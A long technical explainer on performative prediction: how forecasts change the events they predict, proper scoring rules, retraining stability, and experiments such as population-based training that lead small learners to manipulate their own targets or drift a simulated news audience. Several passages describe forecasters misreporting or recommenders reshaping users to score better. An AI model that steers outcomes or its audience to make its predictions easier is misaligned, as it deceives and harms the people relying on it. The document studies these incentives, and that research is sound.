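With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given steepness. A three-outcome forecast is a point in a triangle. G is a bowl-shaped surface above the triangle, so a forecaster can misreport along a contour line, where G stays the same.

The exponential rule worked because it made the curve bend sharply relative to its steepness. Along a contour, however, the surface's curvature equals its steepness divided by the contour's radius. Making the surface steeper raises its curvature in the same proportion, so only a smaller radius would help. The radius cannot be small everywhere, because the surface has to cover the whole triangle. Oesterheld and colleagues find a nearly straight stretch of contour and construct a reaction function for which reporting a point further along it moves the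 true probabilities uphill. That misreport then scores higher than any sufficiently accurate report.

The error that the proof guarantees is small, roughly 0.013 times the strength of the influence when the influence is weak, so a tolerable rule for three outcomes may still exist. The theorem also assumes the designer knows only how steep f can be, and one who knew more about the audience might do better.

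### Accurate forecasts with different consequences

When several forecasts would be accurate, a rule that kept the forecaster accurate would still leave it a choice among them. In the bank example, the three accurate forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, have expected losses of 0.045, 0.12 and 0.045 under half the squared error. A forecaster limited to these would avoid 0.6, but its score would give it no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. Under the exponential rule with a large K, it would print a forecast near 0.9, and under a mirror-image rule that rewarded low probabilities, it would print one near 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring accurate forecast of a yes-or-no event is always the highest or the lowest one available.

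Misreporting gives readers wrong information, and the outcomes can expose it. If a forecaster repeatedly gave 0.325 for events with probability 0.3775, the gap between its forecasts and the observed frequency would be expected to reach two standard errors after about 340 outcomes. But a forecaster that chose 0.9 over 0.1 for the bank would give readers correct information about a run it was helping to cause, and its accuracy record would look faultless.

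A small misreport can also greatly change the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a reaction function that rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8 and is flat from there on. The only self-consistent forecast is therefore 0.8, but the forecast that maximises the score under squared error is 0, which gives the event a probability of 2.4%. That forecast is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, yet it makes the event almost 78 points less likely than the self-consistent forecast would. Such a drop would be very good if the event is a bank run, but very bad if it is a successful vaccination campaign.

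One way to weaken the incentive is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. If a forecast of many infections leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections, no single forecast may be accurate. But the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Ordinary proper scoring rules still don't guarantee honesty, because the forecasts can affect which response policymakers choose, and so which prediction is tested.

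Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring a forecast only on an unbiased estimate of its inaccuracy. For squared error, this means keeping (p − f(p))² and dropping the part that depends on how predictable the event is. The estimate requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same announcement. With two, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − f(p))². In the linear example, the product averages about 0.0028 at 0.325 and zero at 0.4, so even a forecaster that took its influence into account would do best to announce 0.4. In the bank example, it averages zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts have the same expected score.

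## Do trained learners leave available influence unused?

Supervised retraining omits the influence term, which would often lead a forecaster to misreport. To test whether this omission changes learners' behavior, experimenters build an environment where a learner can do better by influencing its targets. They then compare a learner whose training treats the targets as fixed with one whose training accounts for its effect on them, directly or indirectly. The main such experiments date from 2020 and 2021.

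### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting more accurately, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

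They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the bank example, an incentive to print 1 is present because that forecast has the lowest expected loss. Supervised retraining has no direct term rewarding influence, which is a reason to expect the incentive to stay hidden.

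A learner may fail to pursue an incentive that has been revealed to it, which makes negative results hard to interpret. It may leave influence unused because nothing in its training favours using it, or because it is too small, has too little data or was unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their main environments so simple that a learner could be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

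### Two targets and a threshold

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and only two adjustable numbers, its predictions of two random quantities, A and B. Both quantities average zero, so the best prediction of each under squared error is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 at the next step instead of random.

Predicting just over 0.5 for B, whose variance is 1, adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on B but eliminates the variance of A one step later. If A normally has a variance of 1 too, a learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for B has a total expected loss of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for a learner that predicts 0 for both. The incentive therefore exists, and it favours a wrong prediction for B.

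Plain gradient descent almost never exploited the effect. At every step, the error on B pulls the prediction of B back towards 0. The resulting reduction in error on A comes one step later, in a loss that the software treats as unrelated to the earlier prediction of B.

This does not quite test the influence term, though. The variance of A jumps at 0.5 and is constant on either side, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. An update that included the influence term would therefore also push the prediction of B back towards 0. A training procedure can find the reduction in loss only by comparing the losses of learners that predict more than 0.5 with the losses of learners that don't.

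*Population-based training* makes such comparisons. It trains many learners side by side and pauses after a fixed number of steps, called the *interval*. It then overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Between pauses, each learner trains by ordinary gradient descent. The supervised test ranked learners by their loss at the last step of the interval. Noise in the updates can push a learner's prediction of B above 0.5. Its next loss then tends to be lower, so the procedure copies its parameters, and with them the wrong prediction.

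With population-based training and a large population, learners often did predict more than 0.5 for B. The loss function was the same as before.

### Population size and interval

Krueger and colleagues expected more failures with larger populations and shorter intervals, and found them. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that finds the effect by chance, and one such learner is enough to start the copying. Shorter intervals mean more rounds of copying, with less gradient descent between rounds to pull the predictions back.

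They also varied both settings in a reinforcement-learning test, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −1/2. The learners used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, set to count only the current reward. They should therefore defect, so steady cooperation counts as a failure.

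Learners trained by REINFORCE alone passed. Under population-based training many cooperated, provided that the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

### Failures without any look-ahead

When the interval is several steps, the cooperation can be explained by the ranking coming late enough for a learner to have benefited from its earlier moves. But Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation at an interval of one, which this cannot explain. At that interval, the procedure ranks learners on a single reward after a single move, and defecting earns more at that step whatever the previous move was.

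They suggest that the ranking picks up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, and that earlier move, rather than its current one, makes its reward higher. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the procedure copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. If we carry the example forward, both defectors then earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0. The procedure now overwrites the defectors, and by the sixth step all five learners cooperate again.

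Two control experiments distinguish between the explanations. In one, Krueger and colleagues replaced the ranking and copying with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the parameters to maximise total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only at intervals longer than one, as expected if look-ahead is the cause.

The other control used Q-learning, with no population and no outer procedure. The Q-learner kept an average of the immediate reward for each move. It chose a move at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the move with the higher average. If its previous move had been equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the averages would have been 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would have defected. But such a learner tends to repeat its moves, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation, where the reward is 0, and most of its defection follows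 defection, where the reward is −1/2.

In three of five runs, the two averages stayed close together and the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. In a set of 30 runs that included those five, ten failed. The cooperation persisted when the original runs continued from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

These failure rates depend on a favourable start. Krueger and colleagues gave each Q-learner an artificial memory of having defected for a reward of −1/2 and started it as if its previous move had been to cooperate. Without this setup, the learner always ended up defecting. The experiment shows that such a failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

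The Q-learner result is still a warning for anyone who wants a learner to ignore its influence, because the Q-learner counted only immediate rewards and nothing ranked it against other learners. The error came from comparing the average rewards of different outputs when those averages partly reflected the learner's own earlier outputs. Supervised retraining does not compare outputs by their average rewards.

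### A simulated news audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender predicts which type of article the user will click, and the site puts an article at the top of the page. Seeing it makes that type of user more interested in similar articles. It also makes them more likely to return, by an amount that depends on how much they already liked such articles. The recommender was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained by supervised learning on the clicks.

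One experiment compared 20 runs of ordinary training with 20 runs of population-based training, using the same random seeds. Each run had 20 recommenders, and the population-based version copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. In a typical run, one type of user dominated the audience after a few hundred steps.

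Some drift was built into the simulation. A more accurate recommender might also cause more drift, even without selection for it, because it shows people more of what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training at low accuracy, and with more drift only above 60% accuracy. They interpret this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. That is plausible, but they pooled results from all time steps, and accuracy and drift both tend to grow during a run, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

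The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the mix changed faster than the users' interests did.

### Giving the benefit to someone else

One way to stop a learner from benefiting from its own earlier influence is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates in the dilemma then raises the next reward of the learner that replaces it. The two learners are ranked against each other, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's rank.

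Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of plain training, and it prevented majority cooperation in every Q-learning run. It was less effective in small populations with short intervals. Ten learners with an interval of one still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work in the news simulation. The drift stayed about the same under population-based training, and swapping mainly slowed learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the simulated audiences diverge, so a recommender moved to a new audience faces a different task.

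The method also needs copies of the environment that don't affect one another. Several forecasters of local bank runs could perhaps rotate among distant towns, but forecasters of a national election would all share one electorate.

### Adding the term to ordinary retraining

Population-based training changed which learners survived, but it did not calculate the influence term. Izzo and colleagues estimated the term, added it to ordinary retraining, and compared the result with ordinary retraining alone on five synthetic tasks. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.1 and, depending on the task, 500 or 1,000 data points from each deployment.

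Their method, *performative gradient descent*, relies on records of earlier deployments. In the simplest case, the data follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model. After each deployment, the method stores the model's parameters and the average of the new data. It compares these records to estimate how quickly the mean moves when the parameters change, then uses the formula for the normal distribution to convert that rate into the log-probability version of the influence term. The first updates are ordinary ones because there are no earlier deployments to compare yet.

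For four of the tasks, their published constants determine the parameters at which each method settles and the expected losses there.

| Task | Ordinary retraining settles at | Expected loss | With the influence term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter, curved response | −1 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.38 |
| One parameter, two groups of data | −0.71 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.04 |
| Prices of five goods | about 4.4 each | 0 | about 2.2 each | −35.9 |
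| Linear regression | 8.0 | 202 | −0.84 | 5.6 |

In the pricing task the loss is negative revenue, so the influence term is worth 35.9 in expected revenue. As with the seller's profit margin, ordinary retraining raises each price until average demand is zero. The new method did the same for its first 14 updates, but once it began to use its estimate of how customers react, prices came back down towards the best ones. Because this reversal happened within a single run, it is good evidence that the added term changed the result, rather than some other difference between the methods.

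In the fifth task, spammers rewrite their messages in response to a spam filter. Adding the influence term lowered the loss by roughly 9%. Fitting a new filter completely to each batch of data did worse than either method and alternated between two filters.

The dramatic regression result depends on extreme constants. The model predicts y from x with a coefficient θ, and the true coefficient is 1.67 + 1.67θ, so any change in θ moves the true coefficient 1.67 times as far. Only a penalty on large coefficients keeps ordinary retraining from diverging, and that penalty also makes its final model inaccurate. The model predicts 8.0x when the true average is about 15.0x, whereas the method with the influence term predicts −0.84x when the true average is about 0.26x. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether giving up accuracy for influence beats accurate forecasting.

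The method's estimate depends on information that a file of questions and outcomes doesn't contain. Its users must know what family of distributions the data come from. For the task with two groups, Izzo and colleagues gave the method each data point's group. For the spam filter, they assumed that legitimate email does not react and that spam reacts to only one of the filter's two parameters. They also require at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so the method in this form can't be used on a network with billions of parameters.

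The estimate's accuracy also depends on the size of the updates, because the estimate divides a change in the data by a change in the parameters. Sampling noise dominates it when the updates are small, and it misses any curvature in the response when they are large.

### Targets that a network makes itself

When a network produces its own targets, the training software has a path through them that a developer can block with one line of code. It has no such path through newspaper readers. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested the effect of blocking the path in SimSiam, a system that learns from photographs without labels.

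SimSiam makes two randomly altered versions of a photograph, and a network called the encoder turns each version into a list of numbers. A small second network, the predictor, then tries to predict one list from the other. Because the same encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, training can lower the loss either by improving the predictions or by making the encoder produce the same list for every photograph. The second outcome, called collapse, makes the lists trivially easy to predict but useless.

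SimSiam normally applies a stop-gradient to the target. After training it this way, Chen and He tested how useful the lists were by fitting a simple classifier to them, which identified 67.7% of test images correctly among 1,000 categories. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, so that training used the full gradient, the loss dropped almost immediately to its lowest possible value, but the lists stopped varying from image to image and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing. A forecaster that lowered its loss by making events more predictable would be doing something similar.

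With the stop-gradient but no predictor, the model still collapsed, and accuracy was again 0.1%. Each version of a photograph is the target in one half of the loss and the source of the prediction in the other. Without a predictor, the two halves differ only in which version is the target, so each half supplies the gradient that is blocked in the other. The combined update has the same direction as the full gradient and half its size. A loss with only one of the halves also failed without a predictor, so this symmetry is not the only cause of collapse.

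Chen and He propose that SimSiam in effect alternates between fitting its predictions to the current targets and updating the targets. Retraining a public forecaster alternates in a similar way, except that the new targets come from people's behaviour. The comparison is limited because outside facts anchor a forecaster's targets but not SimSiam's. If a forecaster gave the same probability to every question, events unaffected by its forecasts would still reveal its errors.

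*Temporal-difference learning* is a closer analogue because it trains predictions of the future. A reinforcement-learning system uses it to estimate the total reward that will follow from its current situation. The system trains each estimate towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next situation, without waiting for the final result.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.3 in March and, after further news, 0.5 in April. The usual *semi-gradient* update treats the April forecast as fixed. At a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the March forecast to 0.32 and leaves April at 0.5. The *residual-gradient* update, introduced in *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995), follows the slope with respect to both forecasts, so it moves March to 0.32 and April to 0.48. This brings the April forecast closer to the older one but makes it less faithful to the newer information.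 *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson, 2019) reports a theorem by Li that temporal-difference learning gives estimates closer to the true values, while the residual gradient gives successive estimates that agree better with each other.

An update that followed the full slope of the squared difference between successive forecasts would also be biased towards predictable targets. Suppose the April forecast will be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, depending on the news, and the March forecast is 0.5. The March forecast is exactly right on average, but its squared difference from April's is always 0.09. The general reason, given in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), is that averaging and squaring do not commute. The average squared difference includes the variance of the target. Following the full slope would reduce that variance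 by pulling 0.2 and 0.8 towards 0.5, which would make the April forecasts easier to anticipate and less informative.

A correct residual gradient avoids this bias by using two independent samples of what comes next. For the same reason, Boeken and colleagues needed two outcomes after the same announcement.

Treating the target as fixed also has drawbacks. Most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate values with semi-gradient methods, according to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These methods treat the target as fixed, but the current parameters generate it, so it moves whenever they do. Settai (2026) notes in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* that this can make training unstable. Residual-gradient methods have firmer convergence guarantees but usually learn more slowly.

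On 33 simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested a mixture that gave the target side's gradient 5% of its full weight. Combined with an extra technique to stabilise both sides, the mixture improved a standard algorithm's learning curves by a median of 20%. On the task they used for tuning, every version failed when the weight was 80% or more. They did not need two samples because the simulations were almost deterministic.

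When a reinforcement-learning system is trained with a semi-gradient, its influence on the world still affects its training, because it chooses actions for the rewards that follow and those rewards enter its targets. The update leaves out only how changing the parameters would change the system's own next estimate.

### From two numbers to a language model

The learners in these influence experiments were tiny. The supervised unit test had two adjustable parameters, the REINFORCE learner had one, and the models of Izzo and colleagues had between one and five. The designers also built the influence into each environment and made it strong enough to matter. Gradient descent on fixed targets left large gains from influence unused, and learners took such gains once the designers added selection or an estimated influence term. This is decent evidence that the training procedure can determine whether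 a learner uses its influence, even when the loss function stays the same. The experiments don't show how often a large forecasting model would behave like these small learners.

None of these experiments trained a language model on outcomes that its own forecasts had affected. A direct test could use simulated readers with the reaction function f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p. Researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same questions. Training would treat outcomes as fixed for the first copy and add the influence term from the known formula for the second. If the small experiments are a good guide, the first copy's forecasts should settle near 0.4 and the second's near 0.325.

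## Where does repeated retraining settle?

Supervised retraining doesn't reward a forecast for its influence, but it does correct errors on outcomes that the forecast influenced. Each new forecast changes the event's probability, and the next update corrects for that too. The average update is zero only where p = f(p), so correcting errors is enough to push a public forecaster towards forecasts that are accurate once announced.

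Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that follow its deployment. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a forecast of a single event under a strictly proper score, this is equivalent to self-consistency. Once the forecaster has announced p, the event has probability f(p), and f(p) is the unique best report for an event with that probability. So p is stable exactly when p equals f(p). In the linear example, where f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p, the forecast 0.4 is stable even though announcing 0.325 would give a lower expected loss. Announcing 0.325 would change the event's probability, but the definition compares both forecasts on an event with probability 0.4, where 0.325 scores worse.

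Oesterheld and colleagues also use a game to describe the difference. One player, the forecaster, chooses the forecast p and is scored on how well it matches a probability q. The other player chooses q and is scored on how well it matches f(p). If they choose at the same time, the equilibria are the self-consistent forecasts. If the forecaster moves first, knowing that the other player will respond with q = f(p), it chooses the score-maximising forecast. Retraining resembles the simultaneous game because each update takes the outcomes as given.

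Stability guarantees less for a model that answers many questions with the same parameters. Suppose a model must give the same forecast for two equally common events, whose probabilities are fixed at 0.2 and 0.6. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.4, where the two errors cancel in the average update. The model is stable there because no other single forecast does better on average, but it is wrong about both events.

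### Full refits and small steps

In repeated risk minimisation, developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model fully to those data and repeat. For a single forecast, with enough outcomes to measure the event's probability exactly, each refit replaces p with f(p). Starting from 0.9 in the linear example, the refits give 0.55, 0.445 and 0.4135, each reducing the distance from 0.4 to 30% of its previous value.

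Refitting can also produce a cycle. If f(p) = 1 − p, announcing 0.3 gives the event a probability of 0.7. When the developers refit and announce 0.7, the probability falls to 0.3. The forecasts alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 for as long as the developers keep refitting, although a forecast of 0.5 would be self-consistent.

Small steps avoid this. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average update moves the forecast a tenth of the way from 0.3 to 0.7, which gives 0.34. The event's probability is then 0.66, and the next average update gives 0.372. Each average update removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so the forecast approaches 0.5 without overshooting.

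Both cases follow from one formula. Let s be a self-consistent forecast, a the slope of f there and η the learning rate. Close to s, an average update under half the squared error multiplies the distance from s by

1 − η(1 − a).

The forecast approaches s if this factor lies between −1 and 1. A full refit corresponds to η = 1, which makes the factor equal to the slope a, so the forecast settles under refitting only if a is between −1 and 1. With small enough steps η, it settles whenever a is below 1. A strongly self-defeating forecast, with a below −1, can therefore settle under small steps but not under refitting.

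Small steps don't help if there is no stable forecast to settle on. In the extreme case that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. Refitting fully each time makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Small steps make it hover around 0.5, rising each time the event happens and falling each time it doesn't. Each of these forecasts is wrong by about 50 percentage points. But the event happens about half the time, so comparing the average forecast with the average outcome would reveal no error.

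### When does refitting converge?

For models with many parameters, the main result is a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues. Refitting converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, under three conditions:

- *The loss is smooth.* Its slope changes only gradually when the parameters or the data change. A constant β limits how fast.
- *The loss is strongly convex.* As a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a bowl of fixed curvature γ. It has no flat stretches and no second valley.
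- *The data are not too sensitive to the model.* If the parameters move by a small distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance, and ε is less than γ/β.

The theorem measures how far the data shift using the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event, this is the difference between the two probabilities, so ε is the steepest slope of f. For half the squared error, with the forecast as the only parameter, β and γ are both 1. The theorem then requires the slope of f to be less than 1 in absolute value everywhere.

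In the proof, sensitivity limits how far the data move when the developers change the model, and smoothness and strong convexity limit how far the best fit moves when the data change. Together, these limits mean that each refit shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times what it was. In the linear example this ratio is 0.3, exactly the rate calculated above.

Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, even the weakest influence can make it fail. In their example, the loss is a positive constant times yθ, the parameter θ must lie between −1 and 1, and every outcome y equals εθ. If θ starts at 0.2, the outcomes are slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The outcomes then turn negative, the best fit becomes 1, and the refits alternate between −1 and 1 forever. A linear loss always puts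 the best fit at one end of the range, however small the outcomes are. Without smoothness, a small change in the data can abruptly change the slope of the loss and move the best fit a long way. The function f(p) = 1 − p violates only the limit on sensitivity, since its slope has size 1 and the theorem requires less than 1.

"Performative Prediction" also proves convergence when each deployment is followed by a single gradient step, but this guarantee requires weaker influence than the one for refitting. With β and γ equal to 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the slope of f has to stay below about 0.43 in size. Yet small steps also converge for f(p) = 1 − p, whose slope has size 1. The theorem's condition depends on how strongly the data react but not in which direction, so the same limit applies to self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. Many other cases that violate the theorem's conditions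 also converge.

### The bank run

The bank's reaction function is one of these cases. At learning rate η, the average update to the newspaper's forecast is −1.5η(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The theorem cannot apply, because it would imply a single stable forecast and this curve has three. The steepest slope of f is about 1.245.

If the newspaper prints 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.476, so training lowers the forecast. The probability falls too, and stays below the forecast until the forecast reaches 0.1. If the newspaper prints 0.7, the probability is 0.718, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 0.9. With small average steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast takes about 110 updates to get from 0.5 to within 0.01 of 0.1, and about 125 to get from 0.7 to within 0.01 of 0.9.

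Full refits settle at the same values sooner. Starting from 0.5, the first three refits give 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and the eleventh is within one percentage point of 0.1.

The forecast 0.6 is also self-consistent, but a forecaster would stay there only if it started at exactly 0.6 and nothing disturbed it. This is because the slope of f is above 1 at that point. If the newspaper prints a forecast slightly above 0.6, the event's probability rises by more than the forecast did. The forecast is then too low, so training moves it further from 0.6. Near a self-consistent forecast where the slope is below 1, the probability rises by less than the forecast, so training brings the forecast back.

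| Self-consistent forecast | Slope of f | Probability of a run if the newspaper prints one point more | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.104 | Back towards 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.612 | Away from 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.906 | Back towards 0.9 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this test for any number of outcomes. Repeated gradient steps that start close enough to a self-consistent forecast converge to it if the learning rate is small and f is not too steep there. For yes-or-no events, a slope between −1 and 1 is flat enough. With more outcomes, f may have to be flatter, because some scoring rules penalise errors much more heavily in one direction than in another.

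### Finite data and single outcomes

So far, the updates have used exact probabilities. Real developers see a limited number of outcomes, so each refit or gradient step is slightly off. Perdomo and colleagues prove that with enough data from every deployment, the model very probably reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there. For refits, their proof allows only half as much influence as before.

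The required sample may be very large. It grows as a power of the precision wanted, and the exponent is the number of quantities in each data point. For a lender that records 11 features of each applicant and whether the applicant defaulted, halving the size of the neighbourhood multiplies the required sample by about 2¹², or 4,096. This is a worst-case figure that covers every kind of reaction. By contrast, a forecaster of one yes-or-no event records only one quantity per data point.

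Retraining is noisiest when the model updates after every outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that this version converges, but they point to an analogous 2020 theorem by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. With a constant learning rate, the forecast keeps moving around the point where it settles on average. If there are several such points, chance can affect which one it reaches.

In 2025, Li and colleagues proved a central limit theorem on how precise the result of a fixed number of refits is, according to *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026). At any given round, the gap between parameters fitted to samples and parameters fitted to the whole population is approximately normal and shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

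Rodemann and colleagues study a harder situation, in which developers repeatedly retrain a model on the same group of people and then release it to everyone. A navigation company might test its forecasts on drivers in San Francisco before extending them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as predicted and the others do the opposite. A forecast can then be self-consistent in the test group but wrong once the public sees it.

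They prove upper limits on the resulting error. The limits become looser as more people in the test group react, and they can grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds if the reactions are strong. The model fitted before anyone had reacted therefore has the best guarantee. These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that retraining makes the model worse in practice.

These bounds can be loose, as an example with German employment records indicates. Among 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. From this, Rodemann and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that a retrained model's logarithmic loss on the population exceeds its training loss by at most 0.3. Always predicting 50% would give a logarithmic loss of 0.69. Nearly all of the 0.3 comes from the allowance for people's reactions, and only about 0.01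 comes from the limited sample.

### Neural networks

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) relies instead on strong convexity in the predictions, which squared error has for any kind of model. People also react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions.

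Full refits provably bring a network close to a unique stable set of predictions if the data are not too sensitive to the predictions. How close depends on how well the network can represent the best predictor at each round. The proof requires a stricter measure of how far the data move, which heavily penalises changes to rare events and rules out reactions that make a previously impossible outcome possible. If the earth mover's distance were used instead, refits could alternate between two models forever.

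The guarantee is conservative. The theorem's condition for neural networks requires a certain ratio to be below 1. For many questions that all have the linear example's reaction function, the ratio is about 1.34, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even though exact refits would remove 70% of the error each time.

Mofakhami and colleagues tested the result on a simulated lender, using real credit records and a neural network with six hidden units. The lender rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk of default plus a constant δ. Rejected applicants return with new values for easily manipulated features, such as the number of open credit lines. A larger δ makes the data less sensitive to the predictions, and the theorem guarantees convergence for δ above about 0.67. They ran the simulation with δ at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the guarantee covers only the two higher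 values, and they report that the results fitted the theory.

This is a mild test. When δ is above 0.67, the lender rejects at least two thirds of applicants whatever the network predicts, so most of the change in the data doesn't depend on the predictions. The rejections also change only the applicants' features, not whether they default, whereas a public forecast changes the outcome itself. And the theorem assumes the developers fit each new network fully before deploying it, which they don't do when they take small steps.

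### Judging a forecaster by its regret

Many learning methods are guaranteed to have low *regret*, meaning that over time they do nearly as well as the best alternative in some comparison group. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with an expert who knows the forecaster's announcements and the reaction function f, but not the outcomes. They score both on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's announcements. The expert's best report is then always f(p), so regret measures only inaccuracy. If the score is half the squared error, regret averages (p − f(p))²/2 per forecast.

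In the bank example, the newspaper would have the same regret whether it always printed 0.3 or always printed 1. Both forecasts are wrong by 5.4 percentage points, so the regret is about 0.0015 a month either way. The expected loss is much lower for 1 (0.027) than for 0.3 (0.094) because printing 1 makes the event more predictable, but regret in this sense doesn't include that benefit.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the scores are strictly proper, their variation is bounded, and f is continuous, average regret falls to zero if and only if average inaccuracy does. The forecasts don't have to converge, since a forecaster could publish 0.1 in some months and 0.9 in others and have no regret. If its forecasts do converge, their limit is self-consistent.

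The result depends on which outcomes are used to score the alternative forecasts. Jagadeesan and colleagues define regret by scoring each alternative on the outcomes that would have followed if the forecaster had announced it. By this definition, printing 0.3 every month has a regret of about 0.067 a month, because printing 1 would have had a lower expected loss. Only a forecaster that approaches the score-maximising forecast has no regret in the long run.

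Prediction markets can also lead to self-consistent forecasts, for a different reason. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the public reacts to a weighted average of many traders' forecasts, and each trader knows f and tries to maximise their own score. A trader with little weight can hardly move the average, so accuracy is nearly all that matters to them. With 100 equally weighted traders, a slope of 0.3 and a scoring rule of half the squared error, no trader's forecast would be off by more than 0.15 percentage points in equilibrium. A single trader with a large weight can still distort the market's forecast.

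### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues regard self-consistency as a standard of honesty. If a forecast matches the event's probability once the forecast is made, readers can base decisions on it. They also expect that a system trained this way could be safer than one that maximises its score, because which self-consistent forecast it reaches depends on where training started and on details of the procedure, rather than on a goal.

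The argument about accuracy is correct, but a forecast can be accurate whether or not the outcome is good. If two newspapers cover identical banks and start with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, retraining makes both perfectly accurate, but the first bank ends with a 10% chance of a run and the second with a 90% chance. In removing an error of less than two percentage points, retraining raised the second bank's chance of a run by 18 points. Readers can't tell from the accurate forecast whether the bank was sound to begin with, as Merton's was.

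Accuracy does not ensure a low loss either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and score-maximising models lie close together when influence is weak. For yes-or-no forecasts scored by half the squared error, the stable and score-maximising forecasts differ by at most the steepest slope of f. If that slope is 0.05, the forecasts are within 0.05 of each other, but if it is 0.6, the bound allows a gap of up to 0.6.

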